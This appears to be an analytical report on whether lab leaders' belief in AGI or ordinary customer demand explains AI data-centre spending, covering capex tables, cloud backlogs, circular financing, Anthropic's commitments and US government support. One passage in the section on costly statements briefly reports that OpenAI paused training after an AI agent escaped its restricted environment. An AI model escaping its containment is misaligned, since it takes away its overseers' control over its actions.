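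The investment was also small enough, at less than 1% of Microsoft's annual revenue of about $126 billion, that Microsoft didn't need to be confident AGI would arrive. If it expected to recover none of the money from ordinary business, but thought the deal gave it a share of AGI worth $100 billion, it would break even if AGI had a 1% chance of arriving. Microsoft reportedly invested $10 billion more in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT had shown that ordinary people wanted the product.

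Conviction therefore explains why the labs existed before there was a market for their products, but it may not explain the hundreds of billions spent later. Even the believers didn't foresee that spending. In a July 2026 interview, translated in 智东西's *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had badly underestimated how much computing power it would need. He also said that the company should not have survived 2019 and 2020, and that Google should have won. These three labs are the ones that succeeded. Other founders may have believed just as strongly in AGI and failed to raise the money, so looking only at the survivors exaggerates how reliably belief leads to spending.

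OpenAI's plans in 2025 are better evidence that belief drives spending on a large scale. In October 2025 the company set out its timeline for automated research alongside a $1.4 trillion computing plan, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Spread evenly over ten years, the plan would cost $140 billion a year, more than eleven times the revenue of a little over $12 billion a year that ChatGPT had been earning shortly before. But ChatGPT was growing very fast, and if its revenue tripled twice, it would reach $108 billion a year. An executive could justify much of the plan by expecting sales to keep growing, without expecting an automated researcher.

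### Did spending change when timelines did?

In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), David Cahn argued that investment and scientific opinion were moving in opposite directions. Cahn is a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, which profits if he correctly judges which AI companies will earn their money back. He thought only AGI could justify the investments then proposed for the coming decade, some of which involved data centres using 100 or even 250 gigawatts.

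Cahn cited three statements as evidence that opinion had changed. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said in December 2024 that pre-training was dead. Pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text, had driven much of the progress until then. In June 2025 Altman described a "gentle singularity", and the same month Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founding researchers, predicted "a decade of agents" instead of AGI in 2027. Cahn also thought that model progress had tapered off despite much larger training clusters, and that GPT-5, OpenAI's main release of 2025, was only an incremental advance.

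He asked readers to imagine two probabilities of AGI, a rising one implied by data centre spending and a falling one implied by what scientists know. He suggested that leaders would have become more cautious if they had followed the science.

Cahn's spending-implied probability is the break-even p from the investment rule, and it can't be calculated from spending alone. In the starting case, the firm was $40 billion short and needed a p of 10% to break even. If it doubles its spending to $200 billion but now expects $160 billion from customers, it is still $40 billion short and still needs a p of 10%. Cahn therefore needs to show both that spending rose and that expected revenue fell well short of the new spending.

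A reader made a version of this objection in a comment on Cahn's essay. The world pays about $55 trillion in wages and produces about $110 trillion of output each year. If AI agents well short of AGI cut wage costs by 1% and raised output by 3%, the gains would be worth 0.55 + 3.3 = $3.85 trillion a year, so the reader argued that $1 trillion of annual spending could pay off without AGI. This shows that Cahn's "nothing short of AGI" is too strong, but the gains would go mostly to the businesses that use AI and their customers. If AI companies collected a tenth of them, they would earn $385 billion a year, which would not support $1 trillion of annual spending.

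Cahn also treated several firms as betting on AGI when some were filling customers' orders. He listed Oracle among the companies going "all in". Its chief executive, Safra Catz, reported a $455 billion backlog of contracted revenue in 2025, according to Quartz's *Is the AI boom actually a bubble*. Oracle could build for those customers without having a view about AGI, though much of the backlog came from OpenAI, whose orders did depend on its leaders' beliefs. Cahn thought Microsoft and Amazon were increasingly pursuing ordinary adoption.

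The evidence that timelines had lengthened is also weaker than it looks. Sutskever criticised a method but did not give a later date. He had left OpenAI to found a company called Safe Superintelligence, which suggests he had not given up on superintelligence. Altman used "gentle" to describe how the change would feel. In the same June 2025 essay he wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", as TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp* reported, and three months later he gave Die Welt his forecast for 2030. Karpathy did change his emphasis, but he had left OpenAI in 2024 and set no company's budget.

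So the people who decided on the spending mostly hadn't become more doubtful, and Cahn's examples can't show what they would have done if they had. Musk is a better test, because he controls xAI and his date for AI smarter than any human slipped by one or two years. xAI kept expanding its data centres. But each of his forecasts was for the following year or two, so the wait he expected hardly changed. A new data centre lasts several years, so someone who always expects AGI in two years will always expect it to arrive while the equipment is still useful. A slipping date reduces spending only if the leader starts to expect a longer wait.

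The slowdown Cahn described didn't last. DeepMind released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, 2026, and Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for the faster pace. Altman said in December 2026 that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'*, 2026). Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet spent about $131 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $78.2 billion in the same quarter of 2025 (Kahn, *AI bubble talk grips the market*, 2025). Spending therefore grew quickly both when prominent researchers seemed to be growing less enthusiastic about AGI and when lab leaders were talking about the singularity. We would expect this if sales drove the spending, but also if the leaders were convinced throughout. The test can't separate these explanations until someone in charge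 of a large budget loses that conviction.

### Meta and Apple

Meta changed course in mid-2025, when it spent $14.3 billion on 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence lab. Neowin's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta wants to bring its superintelligence to everyone* described Meta as buying up the best AI researchers on the market to staff the lab. By October Meta expected capital expenditure of $70–72 billion for the year and more in 2026. Kahn attributed this spending to Zuckerberg's race for superintelligence, which had little immediate effect on revenue.

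Apple had far more revenue than Meta but spent far less on capital expenditure. It spent about $12.7 billion in the year to September 2025, or 3% of its $416 billion in sales, while Meta spent around 36% of its 2025 revenue. In January 2026 Apple agreed to base its next generation of AI models on Google's Gemini, so it could offer its customers frontier AI without training a frontier model.

Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive in 2025, told staff that August that AI was as big as the internet or bigger. But he did not share Zuckerberg's view that a company has to build superintelligence itself and build it early, so Apple behaved like a company that expects to buy whatever the winner builds.

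But the differences between the two businesses would produce the same gap even if both leaders thought alike. Apple earns most of its money from devices and can run many AI features on chips its customers have already paid for. Meta runs everything in its own data centres and uses AI to choose posts and target advertisements, so it recovers part of the cost of its servers through ordinary sales. Meta also depends on phones that Apple and Google control. Zuckerberg wants people to reach their AI agents through Meta's glasses, a sensible way to escape that dependence even if superintelligence never comes.

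Comparing Meta's spending before and after it set up its superintelligence lab removes most of these differences, since its business hardly changed during 2025. In January 2025, about five months before that, Meta already planned to spend $60–65 billion that year, up from about $39 billion in 2024. By October, the midpoint of its planned range had risen by another $8.5 billion, roughly a quarter of the total increase from 2024, partly because of higher hardware prices. A new conviction about superintelligence would explain the Scale deal and the hiring better than it would explain the 2025 data centres. But Meta was also falling behind other labs, and developers had received its Llama 4 models poorly in April 2025, which gave it another reason for both the deal and the hiring.

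### Which statements cost their speakers something?

A belief is harder to fake when acting on it costs money, as Zuckerberg's October 2025 spending plan did. Meta's shares fell 9% before the market opened the next day, while Alphabet's rose on strong search and cloud sales. Meta was then worth about $1.9 trillion, so the fall cost Zuckerberg around $22 billion on paper. He later raised spending again. A leader who only wanted to please shareholders would not have done so, but one who expected better advertising sales might have.

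His written statements are weaker evidence. Field notes in *Mark Zuckerberg promises you can trust him with superintelligent AI* that Zuckerberg published the 2025 superintelligence letter hours before Meta's earnings call. The August 2026 essay came two months before reports of Meta's record stock sale. Daly, a critic who advises companies on using AI, called the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy" in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*. Meta also announced a $1 billion fund for communities near its data centres the day the essay appeared (Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund*, 2026), so the essay helped make the case to local residents for building data centres.

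In August 2025, when OpenAI was worth $500 billion, Altman said, against his own financial interest, that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped its restricted environment. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Because OpenAI gave up time in a close race, the pause is stronger evidence than an essay would be that its leaders think their models are becoming dangerous, and by implication powerful. However, they used the pause to argue for rules that would slow their rivals too, and nobody outside OpenAI has measured how far it set the company back.

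Hassabis gave up daily control of DeepMind in August 2026, saying he wanted to concentrate on AGI, and Nolan reported that Alphabet's shares fell by around 5% on the news. His move is not strong evidence of belief, because the lab was behind schedule and losing senior staff. Jeff Dean's departure the same day is easier to interpret. He left after 27 years to co-found a company that aims to automate research in machine learning and other sciences, and said that being outside a public company would give his team more freedom to make decisions that weren't purely financial. Alphabet invested in the new company, so he didn't have to give up Google's funding to act on his belief.

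Many of the boldest forecasts coincide with fundraising, but these labs raise money so often that the overlap is weak evidence that leaders time their forecasts to attract investors. Altman's "few thousand days" essay came nine days before OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round. Amodei's 2024 essay came six weeks before Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic. OpenAI announced its 2028 date for an automated researcher on the day it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. However, if a lab negotiates with investors for eight months of the year, about two-thirds of its leader's forecasts will fall in those months even if the dates are random.

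## How much of American AI spending do customers and investors explain?

The labs make the boldest forecasts, but Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta pay for many of the data centres. All four had large businesses before the AI boom, and they report their sales, profits and cash quarterly, so anyone can compare what they spend with what customers order. Together they plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, nearly five times as much as in 2023.

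| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $48bn | $78bn | $128bn | $36bn | $79bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $32bn | $53bn | $91bn | $24bn | $51bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $41bn | $76bn | $118bn | $35bn | $45bn | $170bn |
| Meta | $28bn | $39bn | $72bn | $19bn | $35bn | $135–145bn |
| Total (before rounding) | $150bn | $245bn | $410bn | $114bn | $210bn | $720–740bn |

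The annual figures come from the companies, with Microsoft's converted from its July-to-June financial year to calendar years. The plans and the latest quarter's figures come from Fitzgerald. For the same quarter a year earlier, Amazon's and Meta's figures are derived from Fitzgerald's growth rates, Microsoft's comes from Directions on Microsoft (2025), and Alphabet's comes from Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*. Amazon's annual figures and plan exclude finance leases, which are long-term rentals that work like buying on credit, but its quarterly figures include them.

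### What customers are buying

Cloud sales grew fast in the third quarter of 2026. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion, and its operating income, which leaves out interest, tax and gains on investments, rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion (Xinhua, 2026, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*). Sales at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), grew 39%, the fastest rate in nearly five years. Its operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion (Amazon, 2026). Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

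Companies that are building quickly report higher profits than their spending would suggest, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its infrastructure spending in the quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and 40. If the whole $51.4 billion followed that split, it would add only $6–8 billion a year to Alphabet's costs. Alphabet will record the rest in later years, even if its customers have left by then.

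A shortage of computing capacity is better evidence of demand than a profit is. Microsoft says it can't meet its customers' orders. In July 2026 Alphabet warned that its margins would suffer because it was renting expensive capacity from other cloud companies to make up for its own shortage, according to S&P Global (2026). A company that had built far ahead of demand wouldn't need to do this. However, some of the demand is Google's own, since its search engine and AI researchers also use computing power.

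It is less clear whether customers are making money from the AI they buy. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies resisting the price of AI and quoted one critic who thought some open-source models were just as good.

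If most customers see no return, they may eventually stop buying. But the survey weights every company equally, so a bank with a $500 million AI budget counts as much as a firm with ten chatbot subscriptions, and the heaviest spenders may be among the 37%. The resistance was not visible in Amazon's sales by October, when Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models, had grown nearly sevenfold in a year.

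### Cash and the reaction of investors

The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash from their operations minus capital expenditure, fell 70%, from $209.1 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when its capital expenditure was 121% of the cash from its operations, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet's free cash flow would have been negative even without the $5.2 billion European fine it paid that quarter.

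Amazon and Alphabet were therefore spending more than their customers' payments could cover, and had to make up the difference from savings or investors. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the quarter. IEEE ComSoc's *AI risks and backlash increase* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the hyperscalers had raised more than $300 billion of debt so far in 2026, over twice the $136 billion they raised in 2025.

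Shareholders were less willing than lenders to support the spending. Alphabet lost about $500 billion of its market value in one day in October 2026, and Amazon's shares fell too, but Microsoft's rose by about 4% (Chittum). Investors may have been rewarding restraint, since Microsoft's capital expenditure had risen by 30% in a year while Amazon's and Alphabet's had more than doubled.

But Alphabet and Amazon had also disappointed investors on sales. Google's search revenue grew by 12% when analysts expected 15%, and Amazon forecast a weaker holiday season than they had hoped for. Microsoft beat its forecasts. Three companies in one week are too few to tell whether investors were reacting to the spending or to the sales.

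Cheap debt is weak evidence that the market expects AI spending to pay off, because lenders and shareholders can reasonably disagree about the same data centre. A lender needs Alphabet to repay its notes, which it could do even after a very bad investment in AI. A shareholder who bought at a price that assumed fast growth loses money if the growth is good but not fast.

### The market fall of January 2025

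Investors had doubted the demand for AI chips before. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a fraction of the price. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for R1's base model cost under $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Investors worried that if a small Chinese company could do that, American firms might not need so many chips. On January 27 Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, lost 17% of its value, or almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to that point.

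None of the four big spenders cut its plan. Microsoft kept its plan to spend about $80 billion in the financial year to June 2025, and Meta kept the $60–65 billion plan it had announced three days before the fall. In early February, Alphabet announced that it would spend $75 billion in 2025, far more than in 2024, and Amazon announced about $100 billion. All four ended up spending more than they had planned. Nvidia's shares recovered within five months.

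Under the investment rule, DeepSeek's success should have lowered V, the value of being at the frontier, so a leader who was spending only to be there should have cut back. But cheaper AI can also raise R, ordinary revenue, by attracting more customers. Nadella made this argument by citing the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

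Microsoft and Alphabet had commercial reasons to keep spending, since both said at the time that they had more cloud demand than they could serve. Meta had no cloud customers, and Zuckerberg told analysts that spending heavily on infrastructure would be an advantage over time. That reasoning seems to rest more on belief than on customer demand, though Meta's advertising business also needed servers.

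### Comparing the four firms

A firm that follows the market should increase its spending in line with its sales, and of the three cloud companies, Alphabet came closest to doing so. In the year to September 2026, its capital expenditure rose by 114% and its cloud revenue by 103%. Amazon's spending on AWS rose by 102%, while AWS revenue rose by only 39%. Microsoft's capital expenditure rose by 30%, more slowly than Azure revenue, which rose by 48%.

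Microsoft's restraint is surprising because its backlog of contracted revenue was the largest of the three at the end of June. Late deliveries by its suppliers explain some of the gap. Tunguz suggests another reason is that so much of the backlog comes from OpenAI, which pays with money it raises instead of profits. If so, Microsoft is cautious about building for OpenAI despite having worked with it longer than any other cloud company. About two-thirds of Microsoft's spending goes on chips, and Hood said the company could buy them more slowly if demand changed.

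Amazon spends the most, but Jassy doesn't seem to think that one company will win a race to AGI. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, he told analysts in October that he expected six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years, and that most businesses would use several of them. If he expects that, he has little reason to spend money on being first, because Amazon can profit by hosting all of them.

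Jassy is still making a very large bet. He thinks AWS could have $1 trillion of annual revenue in five to ten years, up from a current rate of $184 billion. If AWS grows by 40% a year for the next two years, as he predicts, its annual revenue will reach about $360 billion. To reach $1 trillion on the five-year timeline, it would then have to grow by 40% a year for three more years. On the ten-year timeline, it would have to grow by about 14% a year for eight more years. Even the slower growth requires AI to become a huge business, but AI would not have to match human beings.

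The argument that customers and investors, rather than leaders' beliefs, explain the spending is weakest for Meta, which raised its capital expenditure by 80% without a cloud business comparable to those of the other three companies. Meta told investors in October that its Muse AI was very expensive to run, but that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make it profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale". Some of the revenue meant to repay Meta's spending therefore doesn't exist yet, although its advertising business still pays for many of the servers.

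How often a company mentions superintelligence is a poor measure of what its leaders believe. Fitzgerald recorded no mentions in Amazon's and Google's October presentations, which fits the view that customers drive their spending, but Amazon's Jassy called AI the biggest technological change of our lifetimes without using the word. Meta calls its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in 2025, so the count at either company can rise because an executive names a department. Analysts also influence the count by asking about profit margins.

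Counting Amazon's words also leaves out what its customers believe. One of them, Anthropic, has promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion. In its prospectus, the document it published for investors before selling shares to the public, Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement.

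### Whose orders fill the backlog?

By 2026 four American cloud companies, Microsoft, Oracle, AWS and Alphabet, had about $2.5 trillion of orders between them. S&P Global (2025) gives the figures for autumn 2025. The later figures come from Tunguz for Microsoft, Evans for Oracle, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) for AWS, and *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) for Alphabet.

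| Seller | Backlog in autumn 2025 | Latest backlog in 2026 | Contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic | Contracts as share of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $392bn | $678bn | $295bn | 44% |
| Oracle | $455bn | $638bn | About $300bn | 47% |
| AWS | $200bn | $578bn | $248bn | 43% |
| Alphabet | $155bn | $568bn | At least $121bn | At least 21% |

Most of the contract values come from a tracker described in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). The tracker counts contracts at face value and includes optional amounts, so the shares for Microsoft, Oracle and AWS are approximate and may be too high. The figure for Alphabet may be far too low because it includes only the minimum Anthropic has promised. Anthropic expects to buy an additional $125–150 billion of computing from Google for 2028–2031. If Alphabet counts that in its backlog, Anthropic's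 share would be about 46%.

The two labs therefore account for about 40–45% of the four companies' orders, and for an even larger share of recent growth. AWS's backlog rose by 49% in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's new commitments accounted for more than 80% of the increase, according to a press report quoted by Parekh in *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*. Without OpenAI, the backlog would have grown by about 8%. Microsoft's backlog rose by roughly $310 billion in the year to June 2026, and Tunguz attributes about $220 billion of that to OpenAI. Hood said the backlog grew by 25% excluding OpenAI.

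*Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion* (Evans, 2026) argues that people who worry about a bubble are ignoring how many other customers the cloud companies have. The figures partly support this. Without the two labs' contracts, the four companies have between $1.36 trillion and $1.5 trillion of orders. A year earlier they had $1.2 trillion in total, of which about $300 billion appears to have been Oracle's contract with OpenAI. So orders from everyone else grew by at least half in a year. That is strong growth, but it would not by itself require capital expenditure to grow by 84%.

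The labs matter less to cloud providers' current sales than to their future orders. MZ (2026), who spent nine years signing large Azure contracts at Microsoft, doubts that two customers could explain the growth of such a large industry. As a rough check, Anthropic spent a total of $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, while AWS and Google Cloud together took in about $28.5 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025. Even if all of Anthropic's spending had gone to those two companies, and it had paid them nothing a year earlier, it would explain only about 35% of their growth. OpenAI's payments would add to that, but most of its contracts are with Microsoft and Oracle.

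Alphabet's backlog includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. Alphabet has also promised up to $98.5 billion in backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. If the tenants of those data centres can't pay, Alphabet may have to. The guarantees help AI companies find computing power, but they also expose Alphabet to losses if the customers whose demand justifies its spending fail.

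### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier gives a customer money that the customer uses to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all renting the company's servers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue. If the servers cost $6 billion to run, it reports $4 billion of profit, although no money has come in from outside. Overall, it has spent $6 billion running the servers and received shares in the lab, which are worth something only if the lab can eventually sell its models to others.

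The labs and their suppliers have made many deals of this kind. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic and that Google has an option on $10 billion of its shares. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia together promised Anthropic up to $15 billion, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI was adding $100 billion to its AWS contract.

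Rising valuations of the labs have also inflated their suppliers' profits. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its investment in Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. Alphabet gained $99 billion in the second quarter from its stakes in SpaceX, Anthropic and other companies, then lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third, according to 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026).

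IEEE ComSoc makes the harshest version of the criticism, calling almost all the tech companies' AI profits fake and the arrangement a closed loop. This is partly wrong, because gains on shares affect net income, not operating income, and Alphabet's operating income rose by 30% in the third quarter even as its net income fell by 24%. IEEE ComSoc also says both sides book revenue when a lab rents computing, but the lab books a cost and earns revenue only when it sells something to someone else.

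Anthropic's accounts show that revenue from outside customers now exceeds its computing costs. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was about $33 billion, and it spent about $19 billion on computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion on hand, and that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If most of the money it raised is still in the bank, Anthropic can't have needed the $18 billion from Amazon to pay its computing bill.

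Some of Anthropic's customers buy Claude through the same suppliers, such as Amazon. Sales through cloud marketplaces accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. These customers pay with their own money, so the sales do not make the demand circular. But Anthropic and its cloud supplier can both record revenue from the same purchase, so adding their revenues together would exaggerate the size of the market.

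The suppliers' investments also give them little direct control over how much computing Anthropic buys. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that its strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. A special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can appoint most of the board. People whose views on transformative AI are well known therefore decide whether to buy more computing, even when a cloud company has supplied some of the money.

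OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its position is harder to judge. Microsoft reported that its share of OpenAI's losses reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Since Microsoft owned roughly 30% of OpenAI, the lab probably lost around $10 billion that quarter. It was relying heavily on investors then, and in March 2026 it raised another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion (Your AI Reference, 2026). OpenAI has committed to spend more on computing than Anthropic has, so the case for circular financing is stronger for OpenAI, although there is less evidence about its finances.

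### When one firm's belief becomes another's demand

Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025. A year later it was spending 55% of its revenue on computing, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). According to Anthropic's prospectus, the share fell because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity the company had ordered in advance. In early 2025 an Amazon executive would have seen only a large, signed order, but Anthropic's sales couldn't cover it, and the company depended on investors who shared its leaders' optimism.

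By 2026 Anthropic had enough customers that a cautious manager with no opinion about AGI could have justified buying the same amount of computing. Its leaders' beliefs about AGI help explain why the capacity was ready in time for those customers, and ordinary sales explain why the company can keep paying for it. Neither explains all of Anthropic's spending, because the sales depended on models it had trained before it had the revenue.

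Anthropic has $900.9 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing, with some contracts lasting until 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $452 billion is due before the end of 2030, or roughly $106 billion a year. If computing continued to take 58% of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $183 billion a year, 2.7 times its current rate.

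That is ambitious but doesn't require AGI. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, and two more quarters like that would more than double it. But its computing bill grew by 77% in the same quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that short-term computing rentals turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss. Computing rose from about 48% of revenue to 58%, so even a lab with real customers was again increasing its spending faster than its sales.

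Anthropic bears most of the risk if growth slows. Its customers can leave at any time, but its bills to the cloud companies are fixed, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion in total, even if it doesn't use all the capacity. It can get out of a contract if the supplier seriously breaches it, and can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. In the autumn of 2026 it had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, roughly twice what it owed for the following year.

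These contracts delay the effect of any change of mind. If Amodei decided in 2027 that transformative AI was decades away, Anthropic would still owe minimum payments to Google until 2033 and to Amazon until 2036. Amazon's revenue might barely change at first. The effect would come later, as Anthropic signed fewer new contracts and Amazon then built fewer data centres.

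## How much does the American government direct or pay for?

The American government pays for only a small part of the AI build-out. Most of its grants go to chip factories, and most of its research money goes to scientists. No agency tells Amazon or Meta how many data centres to build. AI companies benefit more from help that doesn't show up as spending, such as faster tax write-offs, land, permits and access to power. The government can also hurt a company that refuses its terms.

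### Money paid and money announced

| Support | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grants for chip factories | $31.5bn | Awarded; $13.1bn paid out by April 2026 |
| Federal stake of about 10% in Intel | $8.9bn | Paid for with grants Intel had already won |
| Pentagon contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Up to $200m each | Signed in mid-2025; the amounts are ceilings |
| Energy Department AI work, financial year 2026 | $889m | Appropriated by Congress |
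| Energy Department AI work, financial year 2027 | $1.97bn | Requested |
| Genesis Mission, AI for science | More than $5bn | Announced in July 2026 |
| Immediate tax write-offs for equipment | Depends on what firms buy | In law since July 2025 |

The largest sum comes from the CHIPS Act, which has little to do with AI labs. Congress passed it in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. The Commerce Department had awarded $30.9 billion by July 2025, according to *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. By April 2026 the awards covered 49 projects at 24 companies, according to GAO, and the total had barely grown despite the data centre boom. The grants may eventually make AI chips easier to get, but they don't pay for data centres.

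Chip factories also qualify for a 35% investment tax credit, according to Legis1. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend that credit to AI data centres and servers. On $500 billion of annual spending, the extended credit would be worth $175 billion a year, several times everything in the table combined.

The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, spends far less. Its *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $769 million for AI in the 2025 financial year and $889 million in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend $889 million in about eleven hours. The request for 2027 is more than twice the 2026 figure, but $1.2 billion of it would go to a new office, largely for AI supercomputers. The rest of the department's AI budget would fall by about 13%. FedScoop reports that the department's Office of Science would also lose 13% of its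 budget.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. The White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies, without separating new money from old (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The agencies are also contributing datasets and research facilities. Skinner (2026) instead describes the same announcement as 278 Energy Department awards sharing up to $5 billion.

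Congress had set aside much less for this kind of work. Granted AI counts $150 million for AI models, available until September 2026, and $115 million for AI in nuclear security. The Energy Department had earlier awarded $320 million and offered another $294 million, and IFP, a think tank, found that most of this money came from the department's regular budget. According to GovCon Wire, the Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million to Genesis in the 2026 financial year and over $1.3 billion in the 2027 financial year, which hadn't started.

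Defence contracts are also small compared with the labs' other sales. If the Pentagon had paid Anthropic the full $200 million, the payment would have equalled 0.6% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

The tax write-off is probably worth more to the big spenders than any of these programmes. Since July 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of servers in the year they start using them. The total deduction is the same as under a slower write-off, so a company gains only by paying tax later. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on servers and pays tax at 21%. Deducting everything at once saves $21 billion immediately. Deducting the cost evenly over five years would save $4.2 billion a year, which is worth about $18.1 billion today at an interest rate of 8%. The faster write-off is therefore worth about $2.9 billion.

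That makes S $2.9 billion in the investment rule. It would lower the break-even probability of transformative AI in the starting case from 10% to 9.3%, which would change few leaders' minds. The effect on cash is larger, because the company keeps an extra $16.8 billion in the first year. That matters to Amazon and Alphabet, which have been spending more than their operations bring in. However, a company can use the deduction only if it has enough taxable profit.

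A deliberately high estimate of one year's government support would include all the CHIPS money paid so far ($13.1 billion), the whole Genesis announcement ($5 billion), the Energy Department's AI budget ($0.9 billion) and the ceilings of the four Pentagon contracts ($0.8 billion). If $500 billion of the big four's spending qualified for the write-off, that would add about $14.5 billion. The total would be roughly $34 billion, less than 5% of the $720–740 billion those four companies plan to spend in 2026. This total overstates the help they get, because it counts some money twice and most of the grants go to chip makers.

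### What the AI Action Plan changed for builders

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Transformer summarises its aims as removing regulatory barriers, speeding up infrastructure projects, discouraging state AI laws and getting agencies to buy more AI. Most of the plan was recommendations, but an executive order that Trump signed the same day gave part of it legal force. The order covered data centre projects that cost at least $500 million or needed more than 100 megawatts of new power. It directed agencies to exempt more of them from environmental reviews, speed up their permits and offer them federal land.

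A week before he left office, President Biden had already signed an order to offer builders federal land, on the condition that they supply clean power to match what they used. Trump dropped that condition, which made it easier to build gas plants.

The change has a limited effect because federal environmental reviews generally apply only when a federal agency owns the land, funds the project or has to issue a permit. Many data centres are on private land and need little federal funding or permission. Their builders have more trouble getting connected to the electricity grid. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a connection grew from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Builders also need approval from state and local authorities, and a federal order can't remove local opposition. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned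 further data centres.

### Stargate

On January 21, 2025, Trump announced Stargate at the White House with Sam Altman, Oracle's Larry Ellison and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son. Stargate was a plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure over four years, and it included no federal money. The first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm backed by the government of Abu Dhabi.

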